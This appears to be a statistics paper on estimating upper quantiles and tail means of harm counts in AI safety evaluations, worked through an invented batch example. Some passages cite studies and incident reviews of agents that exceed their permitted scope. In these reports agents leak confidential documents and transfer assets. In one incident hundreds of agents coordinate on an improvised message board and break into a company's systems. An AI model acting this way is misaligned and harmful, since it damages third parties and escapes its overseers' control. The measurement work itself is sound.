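# Estimating upper quantiles of harm counts in AI evaluations

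## Harm counts, quantiles and quantile regression

Many AI safety evaluations produce counts. An evaluator may count the harmful completions a language model gives to a batch of prompts (a completion is the model's response to one prompt), the times an AI agent breaks a rule during a simulated task, or the incidents in a released product's logs. Evaluators usually report the average of such counts. But people deciding whether to release a system, or how many staff to keep on call for its failures, often need a number of harmful events that few batches exceed. If 95% of batches have that number or fewer, it is the 95th percentile, or the quantile at level 0.95. Statisticians have good methods for estimating quantiles of continuous measurements such as times and weights, but several of these methods fail on whole numbers.

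A harm count is the number of harmful events in one unit of observation, which can be a batch of completions, an episode (one run of an agent through a task) or a whole deployment. A unit's exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm it contains, such as the number of completions in a batch or steps in an episode. Exposure matters when comparing counts because three harmful completions out of 50 are a much worse result than three out of 500.

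### The running example

Suppose an evaluator draws 100,000 completions from one model, in 200 batches of 500, and finds that 163 are harmful. This running example is invented. The 200 batches have the following harm counts.

| Harmful completions, y | Batches | F(y) | Probability of more than y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 44 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
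| 4 | 5 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The column F(y) is the distribution function, the probability that a batch's harm count Y is at most y. In a sample, it is the share of batches with y or fewer harmful completions, so F(2) = (120 + 44 + 18)/200 = 0.91. The last column is the exceedance probability, 1 − F(y), which is the probability that the count is above y.

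The ordinary quantile at level τ, written Q(τ), is the smallest whole number y for which F(y) is at least τ. This is Koenker's definition in the textbook *Quantile Regression* (2005), applied to whole numbers. An upper quantile is an ordinary quantile at a high level, usually 0.9 or above. The F column first reaches 0.95 or more at a count of 3, so Q(0.95) is 3. It first reaches 0.99 or more at a count of 6, so Q(0.99) is 6. Both values are exact for these 200 batches but uncertain as estimates for future batches.

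Quantiles and exceedance probabilities describe the same distribution. An evaluator can choose a probability and find the corresponding count, which is a quantile, or choose a count and find the probability of exceeding it. For a harm count Y with τ-quantile Q(τ), Q(τ) ≤ k exactly when P(Y > k) ≤ 1 − τ. Requiring the 95th percentile to be at most 3 is therefore the same as requiring that at most 5% of batches have more than 3 harmful completions.

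### What the mean leaves out

The mean in the running example is 163/200 = 0.815 harmful completions per batch. Another imaginary model could have the same mean with one harmful completion in each of 163 batches and none in the other 37. Its 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles would both be 1, compared with 3 and 6 in the running example. A team that can review two harmful completions per batch would never fall behind with that model, but would in 9% of batches in the running example.

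Researchers have begun to make this point about AI evaluations. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error, most safety methods limit the expected cost per episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) observe in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that a policy can meet such a limit and still be unsafe in its worst episodes. They call a policy tail-safe only if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is also within the limit. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) likewise describes four training methods that looked alike on average but differed episode by episode.

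*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) put the same 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven language models and had three language models grade the harm in every response. It used graded scores rather than counts, but the comparison is the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly equal mean scores, 0.46 and 0.45, while the averages over their worst 5% of prompts were 3.50 and 3.78. They are the only pair whose order differs between the two measures, and the differences are modest. The main problem with reporting only the mean in these results is that it leaves out the size of the bad cases, which were about four to eleven times the mean.

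The averages over the worst 10% of episodes and the worst 5% of prompts are tail means. A tail mean is the average count among the worst share of units. In finance, it is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall, and a quantile of losses is called value-at-risk. In the running example, the worst 5% is ten batches, with counts 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 9 and 14. These sum to 59, so the tail mean is 5.9.

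Ties need some care here. Abhishek and colleagues define the tail mean as the average of everything at or above the quantile, which does little damage when few scores are equal. Applied to the running example at level 0.95, the same formula would average all 18 batches with a count of 3 or more. That is 9% of the batches instead of 5%, and the result is 4.6. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, avoid the problem by sorting the sample and averaging exactly the worst share. If the edge of that share falls inside a group of equal values, only part of the group belongs in the average. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give the general formula:

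tail mean = λ·Q(τ) + (1 − λ)·M, with λ = (F(Q(τ)) − τ)/(1 − τ),

where M is the mean of all counts strictly above Q(τ). For the worst 4% of the running example, Q(0.96) is 4, M is 7.8 and λ is (0.975 − 0.96)/0.04 = 0.375, which gives a tail mean of 6.4. Direct calculation agrees: the worst 4% is eight batches, so only three of the five batches with a count of 4 go into the average.

People have long disagreed about whether to report a quantile or a tail mean. A quantile marks where the worst cases begin and does not depend on how bad they get. If the worst batch had contained 140 harmful completions instead of 14, Q(0.95) and Q(0.99) would still be 3 and 6, but the tail mean of the worst 5% would be 18.5. Acerbi and Tasche consider this a serious defect. They object even more to the fact that the quantile of a total can exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. For example, if two independent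 deployments each have a 4% chance of ten incidents and otherwise have none, the 0.95 quantile of each is 0. The chance that at least one of them has incidents is 7.8%, so the 0.95 quantile of the total is 10. The tail mean of a total is never more than the sum of the separate tail means.

Sarykalin and colleagues accept that quantiles can conceal rare, very large losses, but say that quantile estimates are more stable than estimates of the tail mean because they do not depend on the part of the distribution that analysts know least about. In the running example, two batches, with counts of 9 and 14, account for 23 of the 59 harmful completions in the tail mean, and a repeat of the evaluation could easily produce no batches with counts that high, or three.

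In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) write the mean, the quantile and the tail mean as weighted averages of Q(p) over the levels p from 0 to 1. The mean gives every level the same weight, a quantile puts all the weight on one level, and a tail mean spreads it evenly over the levels above τ. An evaluator with a good estimate of the whole quantile curve can therefore work out all three.

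### A Poisson model with the same mean

Instead of reading quantiles off the data, an analyst might fit a probability model and take the quantiles from that. The usual first choice for counts of rare and independent events is the Poisson distribution, under which

P(Y = y) = e^(−m)·m^y / y!

The only unknown is the mean, m. Setting it to 0.815 determines the rest of the distribution, including its upper tail.

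| | Running example | Poisson, mean 0.815 |
|---|---|---|
| Batches with no harmful completion | 120 | 88.5 |
| Batches with more than 3 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Batches with more than 5 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Q(0.95) | 3 | 2 |
| Q(0.99) | 6 | 3 |
| Tail mean of the worst 5% | 5.9 | 3.2 |

The Poisson model matches the mean exactly but understates the upper tail. Under the model, only one batch in a hundred should have more than 3 harmful completions, but in the data one in twenty does. The model also underestimates the number of batches with no harmful completions. Both errors come from overdispersion. The variance of the counts is about 2.5, three times the mean, while a Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean.

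Poisson models can fit real counts badly in the same way. In *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes*, Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues (2018) studied the number of outpatient visits that 23,441 people in Oregon made over six months, after a state lottery had offered some of them health insurance. Almost 40% reported no visits, more than 90% reported five or fewer, and a few people reported many more. Poisson regression greatly underestimated the probabilities of zero visits and of high counts. The researchers rejected the Poisson model, with a p-value below 0.001, in a test against a more flexible model that contains it as a special case. The counts in the running example also have a large pile at zero and a long tail.

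### Quantile regression

Evaluators usually want to know how a quantile changes with the model version or the prompt's language or type. Statisticians call such conditions covariates, and the standard method for relating a quantile to them is quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978. The method works because minimising a suitable loss function gives the same quantile as sorting the data.

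The cost in question is the check loss. Let y be an outcome, q a guess at the quantile, and u = y − q the difference. Then

ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1[u < 0]),

where 1[u < 0] is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. An outcome above the guess costs τ for every unit of distance, and an outcome below it costs 1 − τ. With τ = 0.75, underestimates are three times as costly as overestimates. Koenker uses this very case: someone who faces such costs should guess high enough that an outcome below the guess is three times as likely as one above it, and that point is the 75th percentile. At τ = 0.95 the ratio is 19 to 1.

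To see why the minimum is always a quantile, raise the guess q by a tiny amount. The cost grows at a rate of 1 − τ for every outcome below q and shrinks at a rate of τ for every outcome above it. Since a share F(q) of outcomes lies below and 1 − F(q) above, the average cost changes at the rate

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

Increasing the guess q reduces the expected loss while F(q) is less than τ and increases it once F(q) is greater than τ. The expected loss is therefore smallest where F(q) reaches τ.

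For example, graders might rate the severity of harm in five episodes on a continuous scale as 0.4, 1.1, 1.7, 2.6 and 9.2. For τ = 0.75, the total check loss at four guesses is as follows.

| Guess q | Cost from outcomes above q | Cost from outcomes below q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 6.30 | 0.48 | 6.78 |
| 2.6 | 4.95 | 1.15 | 6.10 |
| 3.0 (the mean) | 4.65 | 1.55 | 6.20 |
| 9.2 | 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

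The minimum is at 2.6. Sorting the values gives the same answer, because 2.6 is the smallest of the five that has at least 75% of the outcomes at or below it.

Covariates enter in the way they do in ordinary regression. The sample mean is the number that minimises the sum of squared errors, and if an analyst replaces that single number with a formula containing covariates, the result is least-squares regression. Koenker makes the same replacement in the check loss. The quantile becomes

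Q(τ | x) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)x₁ + β₂(τ)x₂ + …

and the analyst chooses the coefficients that minimise the total check loss over all observations. For an evaluation, x₁ might be 1 for the new model version and 0 for the old one, x₂ might be 1 for prompts in a language other than English, and x₃ might be 1 for role-play prompts. Then β₁(0.95) is the difference in the 95th percentile between the two versions when language and prompt type are the same.

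Each level τ has its own coefficients, so quantile regression can show that a change lowers some quantiles and raises others. Suppose the five scores above belong to the old version, and five episodes with the new version score 0.2, 0.8, 1.5, 4.4 and 6.1. The mean falls from 3.0 to 2.6. Median regression (τ = 0.5) gives a version coefficient of −0.2, since the median falls from 1.7 to 1.5. At τ = 0.75 the coefficient is +1.8, since that quantile rises from 2.6 to 4.4. At τ = 0.95 the quantile falls from 9.2 to 6.1. The new version is therefore better on the mean, the median and the 95th percentile, but worse at the 75th. Poisson regression cannot represent this pattern because, as Chernozhukov and colleagues note, a covariate that raises the mean in a Poisson model must also raise every quantile.

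Quantile regression is already used in AI evaluation, though for capabilities rather than harms. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what benchmark score a developer can hope to reach with a given amount of computing power for pre-training. They fitted S-shaped curves to the 0.98 quantile of thousands of models' scores, using a smoothed version of the check loss. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the curve is at 0.83 for IFEval, a test of instruction following, and at 0.54 for the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. When they checked the curves against later models, the share of models at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six benchmarks. Because only 2% of models are meant to lie above the curve, an error of two points could mean twice as many above it as intended.

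A benchmark score is nearly continuous because it averages over many questions. *Mid-Quantile Regression for Discrete Responses* (Geraci and Farcomeni, 2019) describes classical quantile regression as a method for continuous outcomes, where exact ties are rare. In the running example, however, 120 of the 200 batches tie at zero.

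## Where harm counts come from and what shapes their tails

To get the 200 counts in the running example, the evaluator had to decide how to group the completions, how many to put in each group, what to count as one harmful event and how to judge each completion. Any of these decisions can change an upper quantile while the model's behaviour stays the same, and some can change it without affecting the mean.

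### What counts as one event

Harmful actions are harder to count than harmful completions because actions don't divide naturally into units that are each either harmful or not. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as workers in simulated organisations, on 210 tasks under 16 social conditions, such as a supervisor who demands shortcuts. Each episode lasted five steps. Language-model judges looked for unauthorised disclosures, destructive operations and work that was quietly worse than requested. For each type of harm, they returned a safe or unsafe label and a count of events. For disclosures and destructive operations, the judges were told to count only completed actions, not failed attempts or drafts. Repeats at different steps count separately.

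In one episode, an agent had to coordinate the release of documents without disclosing internal notes. Other simulated agents urged it to send everything at once, and at each of the five steps it ran the same workflow, which published confidential material, emailed an outsider and transferred assets to a temporary address. The disclosure count could be five, for five runs of the workflow, or ten, for five publications and five emails. The transfers also count as destructive operations, so adding the judges' totals would count each run of the workflow more than once. The benchmark's headline measure is the share of episodes with at least one harm, so this episode counts the same as one with a single leaked email.

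Collisions are just as hard to separate. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models by having them steer a delivery agent through simulated streets. The simulator has no minimum interval between collisions with pedestrians, so one long contact can count as several collisions. After it counts a patch of oil, it doesn't count that patch again until the agent has moved 4.5 metres away.

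The simulator also ends the episode if a vehicle hits the agent, which happened in 17 of 288 episodes in the hardest setting. An agent hit by a vehicle early may finish with fewer collisions than one that bumps into pedestrians all the way to its destination. Ranking episodes by collision count could therefore put some of the most serious ones near the bottom.

### Counting past the first violation

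*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* shows how much can depend on counting repeats. Its agents play Craftax, a survival game in which they earn points by gathering resources and staying alive. In the main task, cows, bats and snails are easy food, but killing one is a violation. Farming is the permitted alternative. The researchers compared four training methods:

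- a fixed penalty for each violation, in some versions with the episode ending at the first or fourth violation;
- a weighted sum of game score and penalties, with the weight on penalties varying from 0.1 to 10;
- a budget for the average number of violations per episode, with a penalty that adjusts itself during training until the average meets the budget;
- a budget for each separate episode, with the game score ceasing to count once the episode exceeds it.

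All the agents then played in the same environment, which counted every violation and never ended an episode because of one. The researchers collected about 2,400 episodes for each setting of each method, from three training runs.

All four methods fall on one curve when mean score is plotted against mean violations, and with each method, avoiding nearly all violations lowers the score by 5 or 6 points from about 37. The researchers then compared the violation counts of three agents with similar mean scores, leaving out the fixed-penalty method.

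| Training method | Mean score | Episodes with more than one violation | Mean count in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Budget for the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent clearly has the longest tail, partly because it commits nearly twice as many violations per step as the other two. The two budget agents make a fairer comparison because their mean scores and mean violation rates are similar. Their tail means differ by only 0.10, with reported uncertainties of 0.07 and 0.03. The gap is much wider in a second task, where each unit of wood gathered beyond an allowance of eight is a violation. The worst-decile means in that task are 1.14 and 3.73, although one training run collapsed.

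The agent with a budget for each episode could also see its running total of violations, but this explains little of why its tail was shorter. When the researchers gave the same information to a weighted-sum agent, its tail mean was 1.12, compared with 1.18 for an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar score.

Craftax's built-in achievement flags would have hidden most of this. A flag switches on when the agent first kills a given type of creature and stays on for the rest of the episode, so it doesn't record later kills of that type. The simplest such counter records 1 if an episode has any violation and 0 otherwise. All three agents had a violation in roughly half of their episodes or more, so on this counter all three would have a worst-decile mean of 1 and a 0.95 quantile of 1. With full counts, the 0.95 quantile is 1 for both budget agents and 2 for the weighted-sum agent. The standard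 deviation of 0-or-1 data with mean p is always √(p(1 − p)), so it would add no information beyond the mean.

### Unequal prompts and overdispersion

One likely reason for the overdispersion in the running example is that some prompts are more dangerous than others. Suppose that each batch contains m completions of a single prompt, and that a completion of that prompt is harmful with probability p. The count in that batch is binomial, with mean mp and variance mp(1 − p). Now let p vary from prompt to prompt, with mean π and variance v. The variance of the count Y is the average variance within batches plus the variance of the batch means:

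Var(Y) = E[mp(1 − p)] + Var(mp)

= m(π − π² − v) + m²v

= mπ(1 − π) + m(m − 1)v.

Writing v as ρπ(1 − π) gives

Var(Y) = mπ(1 − π)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part before the bracket is the binomial variance, and the bracket is the overdispersion. The number ρ is the correlation between two completions in the same batch. It is 0 if all prompts are equally dangerous and 1 if each prompt's completions are either all harmful or all harmless. The formula holds for any distribution of p. If p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, Y has the beta-binomial distribution.

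In the running example, m is 500 and π is 0.00163, so the binomial variance is 0.81. The actual variance is 2.49, so the bracket must be about 3.06 and ρ about 0.004. This small correlation roughly triples the variance because the formula multiplies it by 499. It also implies that harm probabilities differ widely between prompts, with a mean of 0.16% and a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points.

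| | Running example | Poisson | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches with no harmful completion | 120 | 88.5 | 128.5 |
| Batches with more than 3 | 10 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| Batches with more than 5 | 3 | 0.04 | 4.7 |
| Q(0.95) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Q(0.99) | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Tail mean of the worst 5% | 5.9 | 3.2 | 6.0 |

The beta-binomial model fits the data much better than the Poisson model but needs one extra parameter. It slightly overestimates both quantiles.

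Differences between prompts cause overdispersion only if completions of the same or similar prompts are grouped in the same batch. If the evaluator shuffled all 100,000 completions before dividing them into batches, each batch would get a random mixture of dangerous and harmless prompts. The counts would then be close to the Poisson column, with quantiles of 2 and 3 instead of 3 and 6, even though the completions were the same. If instead every batch contained one completion for each of the same 500 prompts, the variance would be below the binomial value. An upper quantile per batch is therefore hard to interpret unless the batch corresponds to something real, such as one user's requests or one topic.

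Clusters of events have the same effect. Xu and colleagues ran four of the models in their study on eight routes, with three random arrangements of pedestrians and traffic. DeepSeek's model averaged 55.1 collisions per episode, and this average had a standard deviation of 19.3 across the three arrangements. Independent collisions would give a standard deviation of about √(55.1/8) = 2.6. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the corresponding figures are 2.2 and 1.7. Three arrangements give only a rough estimate of the spread, but chance is very unlikely to explain the sevenfold difference for DeepSeek's model. Long contacts that count several times could produce it, and so could crowds that appear in only some arrangements.

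### Quantiles do not scale with exposure

Doubling the exposure doubles the expected count, so evaluators can convert a mean from one batch size to another by multiplication, but they can't convert quantiles this way. A Poisson count with mean 1 has a 0.99 quantile of 4. With a hundred times the exposure, the mean is 100 and the 0.99 quantile is 124, not 400. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so it grows only from 1 to 10, and the 0.99 quantile of the larger count is roughly 100 + 2.33 × 10. Scaling a quantile down is more dangerous than scaling it up because it underestimates the harm. An evaluator who measured 124 on large batches and divided by 100 would expect no more than one or two events in 99% of small batches, when the correct number is four.

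Overdispersion changes this, and the result depends on how the larger unit is made up. Increasing the batches in the running example from 500 to 50,000 completions raises the mean from 0.815 to 81.5. If each large batch combines 100 independent small ones, their high and low harm rates largely average out, and the 0.99 quantile is about 120. If each large batch contains 50,000 completions of one prompt, a dangerous prompt affects the whole batch, and the 0.99 quantile under the beta-binomial model is about 600, roughly 100 times the original 6.

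Agents add a further difficulty because a run can end before it uses all its exposure. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) treats a run as a series of attempts, each of which can end it through success, a safe stop or an action outside the agent's permitted scope. If success and an out-of-scope action each have a 10% chance at every attempt, with no safe stops, the probability of an out-of-scope action is 44.6% within ten attempts and 49.4% within twenty. If both chances are 1%, the probabilities are 9.1% and 16.6%. Evaluators therefore cannot simply double a result from runs limited to ten attempts to estimate the result for runs limited to twenty.

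An agent may also determine its own exposure. In the street simulation of Xu and colleagues, pedestrians keep moving while a model chooses its next action. A rough measure of exposure, the model's mean response time multiplied by its mean number of decisions, explains 93.4% of the variation in mean collisions among the eight models. In the hardest setting, raising the models' reasoning effort from its default increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode, even though collisions during the agents' own actions fell slightly.

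Dividing by this exposure would reverse some of the rankings. Claude Sonnet 5 has the fewest collisions per episode, 19.6, and Grok 4.6 has the most, 59.5, but per 100 seconds of response time Sonnet has 7.3 and Grok has 2.4. The count per episode is the better measure of danger to pedestrians, because a slow model is exposed for longer on every trip. Dividing by exposure is fairer when the evaluator sets the exposure, as with batch size.

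### Judge error

Judges make mistakes, and even a low error rate matters when harm is rare. Suppose a model never produces a harmful completion, but the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones. The number of false alarms in a batch of 500 is then approximately Poisson with mean 1. Its 0.95 quantile is 3, the same as in the running example, so with such a judge this quantile could not distinguish the model in that example from a harmless one.

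If the harms in the running example were all real and this judge added its false alarms to them, Q(0.95) would rise from 3 to 5 and Q(0.99) from 6 to 9. Missed harms lower the counts, most of all in the worst batches. A judge that misses one harm in five leaves a count of zero unchanged but reduces a count of 14 to about 11.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. A judge may instead repeatedly misclassify one kind of harmless answer. If it wrongly flags 10% of completions in 2% of the batches and makes no errors elsewhere, its overall false-positive rate is still 0.2%. For a harmless model, Q(0.95) would then be 0 and Q(0.99) would be 50. An overall error rate is therefore not enough to correct a quantile.

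Validation samples are often too small to show that a judge is good enough. Luo and colleagues tested their judges on 100 safe and 100 unsafe episodes for each type of harm. The judges correctly labelled 98.0%, 97.5% and 95.0% of episodes as safe or unsafe, but these figures don't measure the accuracy of the event counts. The judge of poor-quality work was the one with 95.0% accuracy, or ten errors in 200 episodes. Its F1 score, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, was 95.2%, which is possible only if nine or ten of those errors were false alarms, so it flagged 9% or 10% of the safe episodes. An evaluator would need about 1,500 harmless examples with no false alarms to establish with 95% confidence that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.2%.

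### Incidents per deployment

Counts from released products have all these problems, and often nobody knows the exposure. Bouke reviewed 22 publicly documented incidents, from January 2025 to September 2026, in which AI agents acted or tried to act outside their permitted scope. Only one happened in ordinary deployment, and the others came from evaluations, internal tests and training. We cannot estimate a quantile of incidents per deployment from a list like this, because it omits deployments without incidents.

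If the 200 batches in the running example were deployments and the evaluator heard only about the 80 with at least one incident, the missing zeros would make Q(0.95) appear to be 5 instead of 3, and Q(0.99) 14 instead of 6.

The number of incidents depends on what the evaluator counts as one incident. The largest case in the review involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared an improvised message board. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bouke lists this as one incident, but an evaluator who counted agents would record about 700.

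OpenAI's report on this case did give one useful denominator, the evaluation's 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates from these figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one ((0.93/198)/(0.07/700)). The total number of discussed tasks cancels out, so this ratio doesn't measure how often agents used the board per task or per attempt.

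Under-reporting, unlike missing zeros, lowers the count. Incident reports usually describe the successful attempt and omit how many attempts the system blocked. In an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), which Bouke cites, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. A count of successes depends on the safeguards as well as the agent, so it can rise sharply if the same agent moves to a less protected system. Successful actions may also go unrecorded. If each harmful event in the running example had a 50% chance of being missed, the expected quantiles would fall from 3 and 6 to 2 and 4.

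Some cases also remain unresolved when the evaluator has to report. Nine of the 22 incident reports leave it unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within the permitted scope, and five do not mention whether it tried to stop. When a second reader independently assessed the same reports, the two readers agreed on whether the task could have been completed within scope in only 55% of cases. Detection also takes time. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, but a count that closed at the end of July would have missed this because the company detected it on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September.

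A single late or disputed case can change a quantile. In the running example, 190 of the 200 batches have three or fewer harmful completions, which is just enough to make Q(0.95) equal to 3. One more confirmed harm in any of the eight batches with a count of 3 would raise Q(0.95) to 4.

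## Why ordinary quantile methods fail on counts

Q(0.95) is fragile in the running example because F(3) is exactly 0.95. Likewise, F(6) is exactly 0.99. Such coincidences are common in samples because evaluators often choose round levels and round numbers of batches. Ordinary quantile methods behave badly at these levels, and some fail at other levels too.

### More than one minimiser

No batch has a count strictly between 3 and 4, so F stays at 0.95 over that interval. The average check loss changes at the rate F(q) − τ, so it is flat there when τ = 0.95.

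| Guess q | Total check loss at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58.85 |
| 3 | 50.85 |
| 3.5 | 50.85 |
| 4 | 50.85 |
| 5 | 55.85 |

Every number from 3 to 4 minimises the loss. The ordinary quantile is 3 only because its definition takes the smallest whole number that qualifies. Software may follow other rules. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, offers thirteen methods for sample quantiles, and its default gives 3.05 for the running example. The method that is probably best when the distribution is unknown, according to its documentation, gives 3.65. Others give 3, 3.5, 3.95 and 4.

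Quantile regression software has the same problem. In quantreg, Koenker's package for the statistical language R, one algorithm stops at a corner of the set of solutions, which here means 3 or 4, and another stops near the middle. The documentation tells users not to worry, because the solutions differ by order 1/n while sampling error is of order 1/√n. That is true when all outcomes are distinct, since neighbouring values move closer together as the sample grows, but neighbouring counts stay one apart however many batches the evaluator runs.

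Covariates do not reliably remove the ambiguity. In *Warning Messages using rq -quantile regressions*, a message to an R mailing list, Koenker (2006) explains that multiple solutions are rare with continuous covariates but relatively common with discrete ones. Model version, language and prompt type are all discrete.

An evaluator can get a unique answer by choosing a sample size for which nτ is not a whole number. Dropping one of the 200 batches does this, but the answer then depends on which batch is dropped. The 0.95 quantile of the remaining 199 is 4 if the dropped batch had three or fewer harmful completions, and 3 if it had more.

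### Estimates that do not settle

Now suppose that the table of the running example describes the model's true behaviour, so that F(3) is 0.95 for all future batches and not only for these 200. The evaluator draws 200 new, independent batches. Their 0.95 quantile is 3 or less exactly when at most ten of them have more than 3 harmful completions. Each batch has a 5% chance of that, so the probability is

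P(sample quantile ≤ 3) = Σ C(200, j)·0.05^j·0.95^(200−j), summed over j = 0 to 10, = 0.583.

*Discrete Quantile Estimation* (Frydman and Simon, 2007) derives the full distribution of a sample quantile in this way. In the running example, the sample quantile is 2 in 2.5% of evaluations, 3 in 55.8%, 4 in 40.4% and 5 or more in 1.3%. Two model versions that behaved identically would have different sample 0.95 quantiles in 52% of comparisons.

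More data does not help at τ = 0.95, but it does at levels inside a step of F. The table compares τ = 0.95 with one such level, τ = 0.9, which lies between F(1) = 0.82 and F(2) = 0.91.

| Batches | Chance that the 0.95 quantile is 3 or less | Chance that the 0.9 quantile is 2, the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 58% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 53% | 94% |
| 20,000 | 51% | over 99.9% |

*Bootstrapping Sample Quantiles of Discrete Data* (Jentsch and Leucht, 2014) illustrates the problem with a fair coin, scoring heads as 0 and tails as 1. The median, defined as the smallest value with at least half of the probability at or below it, is 0. The sample median is 0 whenever at least half of the flips are heads, which has a probability of exactly 1/2 for an odd number of flips and slightly more for an even number. Even after a million flips, the sample median is about equally likely to be 0 or 1.

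They prove that the same happens with any count. If F(Q(τ)) is exactly τ, the sample quantile tends to equal Q(τ) half the time and the next possible value the other half as the sample grows. If F(Q(τ)) is greater than τ, so that τ lies strictly inside a step, the sample quantile is consistent, meaning that the probability that it equals the true value tends to 1. Both results also hold for many kinds of dependent data, such as successive counts from a monitoring log. For independent data, Frydman and Simon show that the probability of a wrong answer inside a step falls roughly exponentially with the sample size, much faster than the usual 1/√n rate.

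A real model's F(3) will almost never be exactly 0.95, so in principle enough data will identify the correct quantile in nearly every case. But the amount needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between τ and the nearest edge of a step. If the true F(3) were 0.955, an evaluator would need about 4,600 batches for a 95% chance of getting the correct answer, 3. With 200 batches, the chance of getting 3 or less is only 71%.

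### Error bars without a density

For continuous data, the variance of a sample quantile in a large sample is approximately

τ(1 − τ)/(n·f²),

where f is the probability density at the quantile, which is the slope of F there. The part τ(1 − τ)/n is the variance of the share of a sample that falls at or below a fixed point. Dividing by the squared slope converts an error in probability into an error in the outcome. Where F is steep, a small error in probability moves the quantile only slightly.

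A count has no density to put into the formula. F is flat between whole numbers, so f is zero there and the formula gives an infinite variance. F jumps at each whole number that can occur, so its slope there is infinite and the formula gives a variance of zero.

Software can still print a standard error, because it estimates the slope from the data. One common estimate divides a small change in the level by the resulting change in the quantile. In the running example, moving from 0.945 to 0.955 raises the quantile from 3 to 4, which gives a slope of 0.01 and a standard error of 1.54. The quantile also rises from 3 to 4 between 0.94 and 0.96, and between 0.93 and 0.97, so the standard error falls to 0.77 and then 0.39 only because the interval is wider. Around τ = 0.93, levels of 0.92 and 0.94 both have a quantile of 3, so the estimated slope is infinite and the standard error is zero.

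If the table is the true distribution, the actual standard deviation of the sample quantile at τ = 0.95 is 0.56. It would approach 0.5 as the evaluator added batches, because the estimate would be 3 half the time and 4 the other half. Under the formula, the standard error would instead halve each time the sample quadrupled.

No rescaling of the error makes the normal approximation work. Ramachandramurty and Rao (1973), in *Some Comments on Quantiles and Order Statistics*, prove that inside a step the error of a sample quantile tends to zero even when multiplied by any growing factor, because the estimate eventually equals the true quantile exactly. *Quantile Regression with Interval Data* (2017) calls this kind of result super-consistency and notes that it leaves no normal distribution from which to build an error bar. At the edge of a step, the estimate keeps switching between two values,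 and magnifying the error pushes them further apart.

Switching to a tail mean solves only part of this problem. Gribkova, Wang and Zitikis (2025), in *Fundamentals of non-parametric statistical inference for integrated quantiles*, simulated a variable that is continuous except for a gap from 0.5 to 1.5, with half of its probability on each side. The sample median kept landing on one side of the gap or the other. The average of the upper half, multiplied by its share of the probability, settled on the correct value, but its errors were clearly not normally distributed even with 100,000 observations per sample.

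In the running example, moving one batch between 3 and 4 harmful completions affects the tail mean of the worst 5% in one direction but not the other. If one batch had 4 instead of 3, the tail mean would still be 5.9, because the new 4 could only replace another 4 in the tail. If one batch had 3 instead of 4, the tail mean would fall to 5.8.

### The bootstrap at a step

When analysts lack a formula for an error bar, they often use the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. They draw n observations from the sample with replacement, recompute the estimate, repeat this many times and use the spread of the results as the error bar. With continuous data, the bootstrap removes the need to estimate the density separately. *QANOVA* (2019) notes that the bootstrap variance of a median converges to the value that the density formula gives.

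The bootstrap fails at the edge of a step. Suppose again that F(3) is 0.95, and that three evaluators each draw 200 batches from the same model. They find 7, 10 and 13 batches with more than 3 harmful completions, which is ordinary variation around the expected 10. Each evaluator then bootstraps the 0.95 quantile.

| Batches with more than 3 | Bootstrap probability of a quantile of 3 or less | True probability |
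|---|---|---|
| 7 | 91% | 58% |
| 10 | 58% | 58% |
| 13 | 24% | 58% |

The evaluator with seven such batches would be fairly confident that the quantile is at most 3, and the one with thirteen would be fairly confident that it is above 3.

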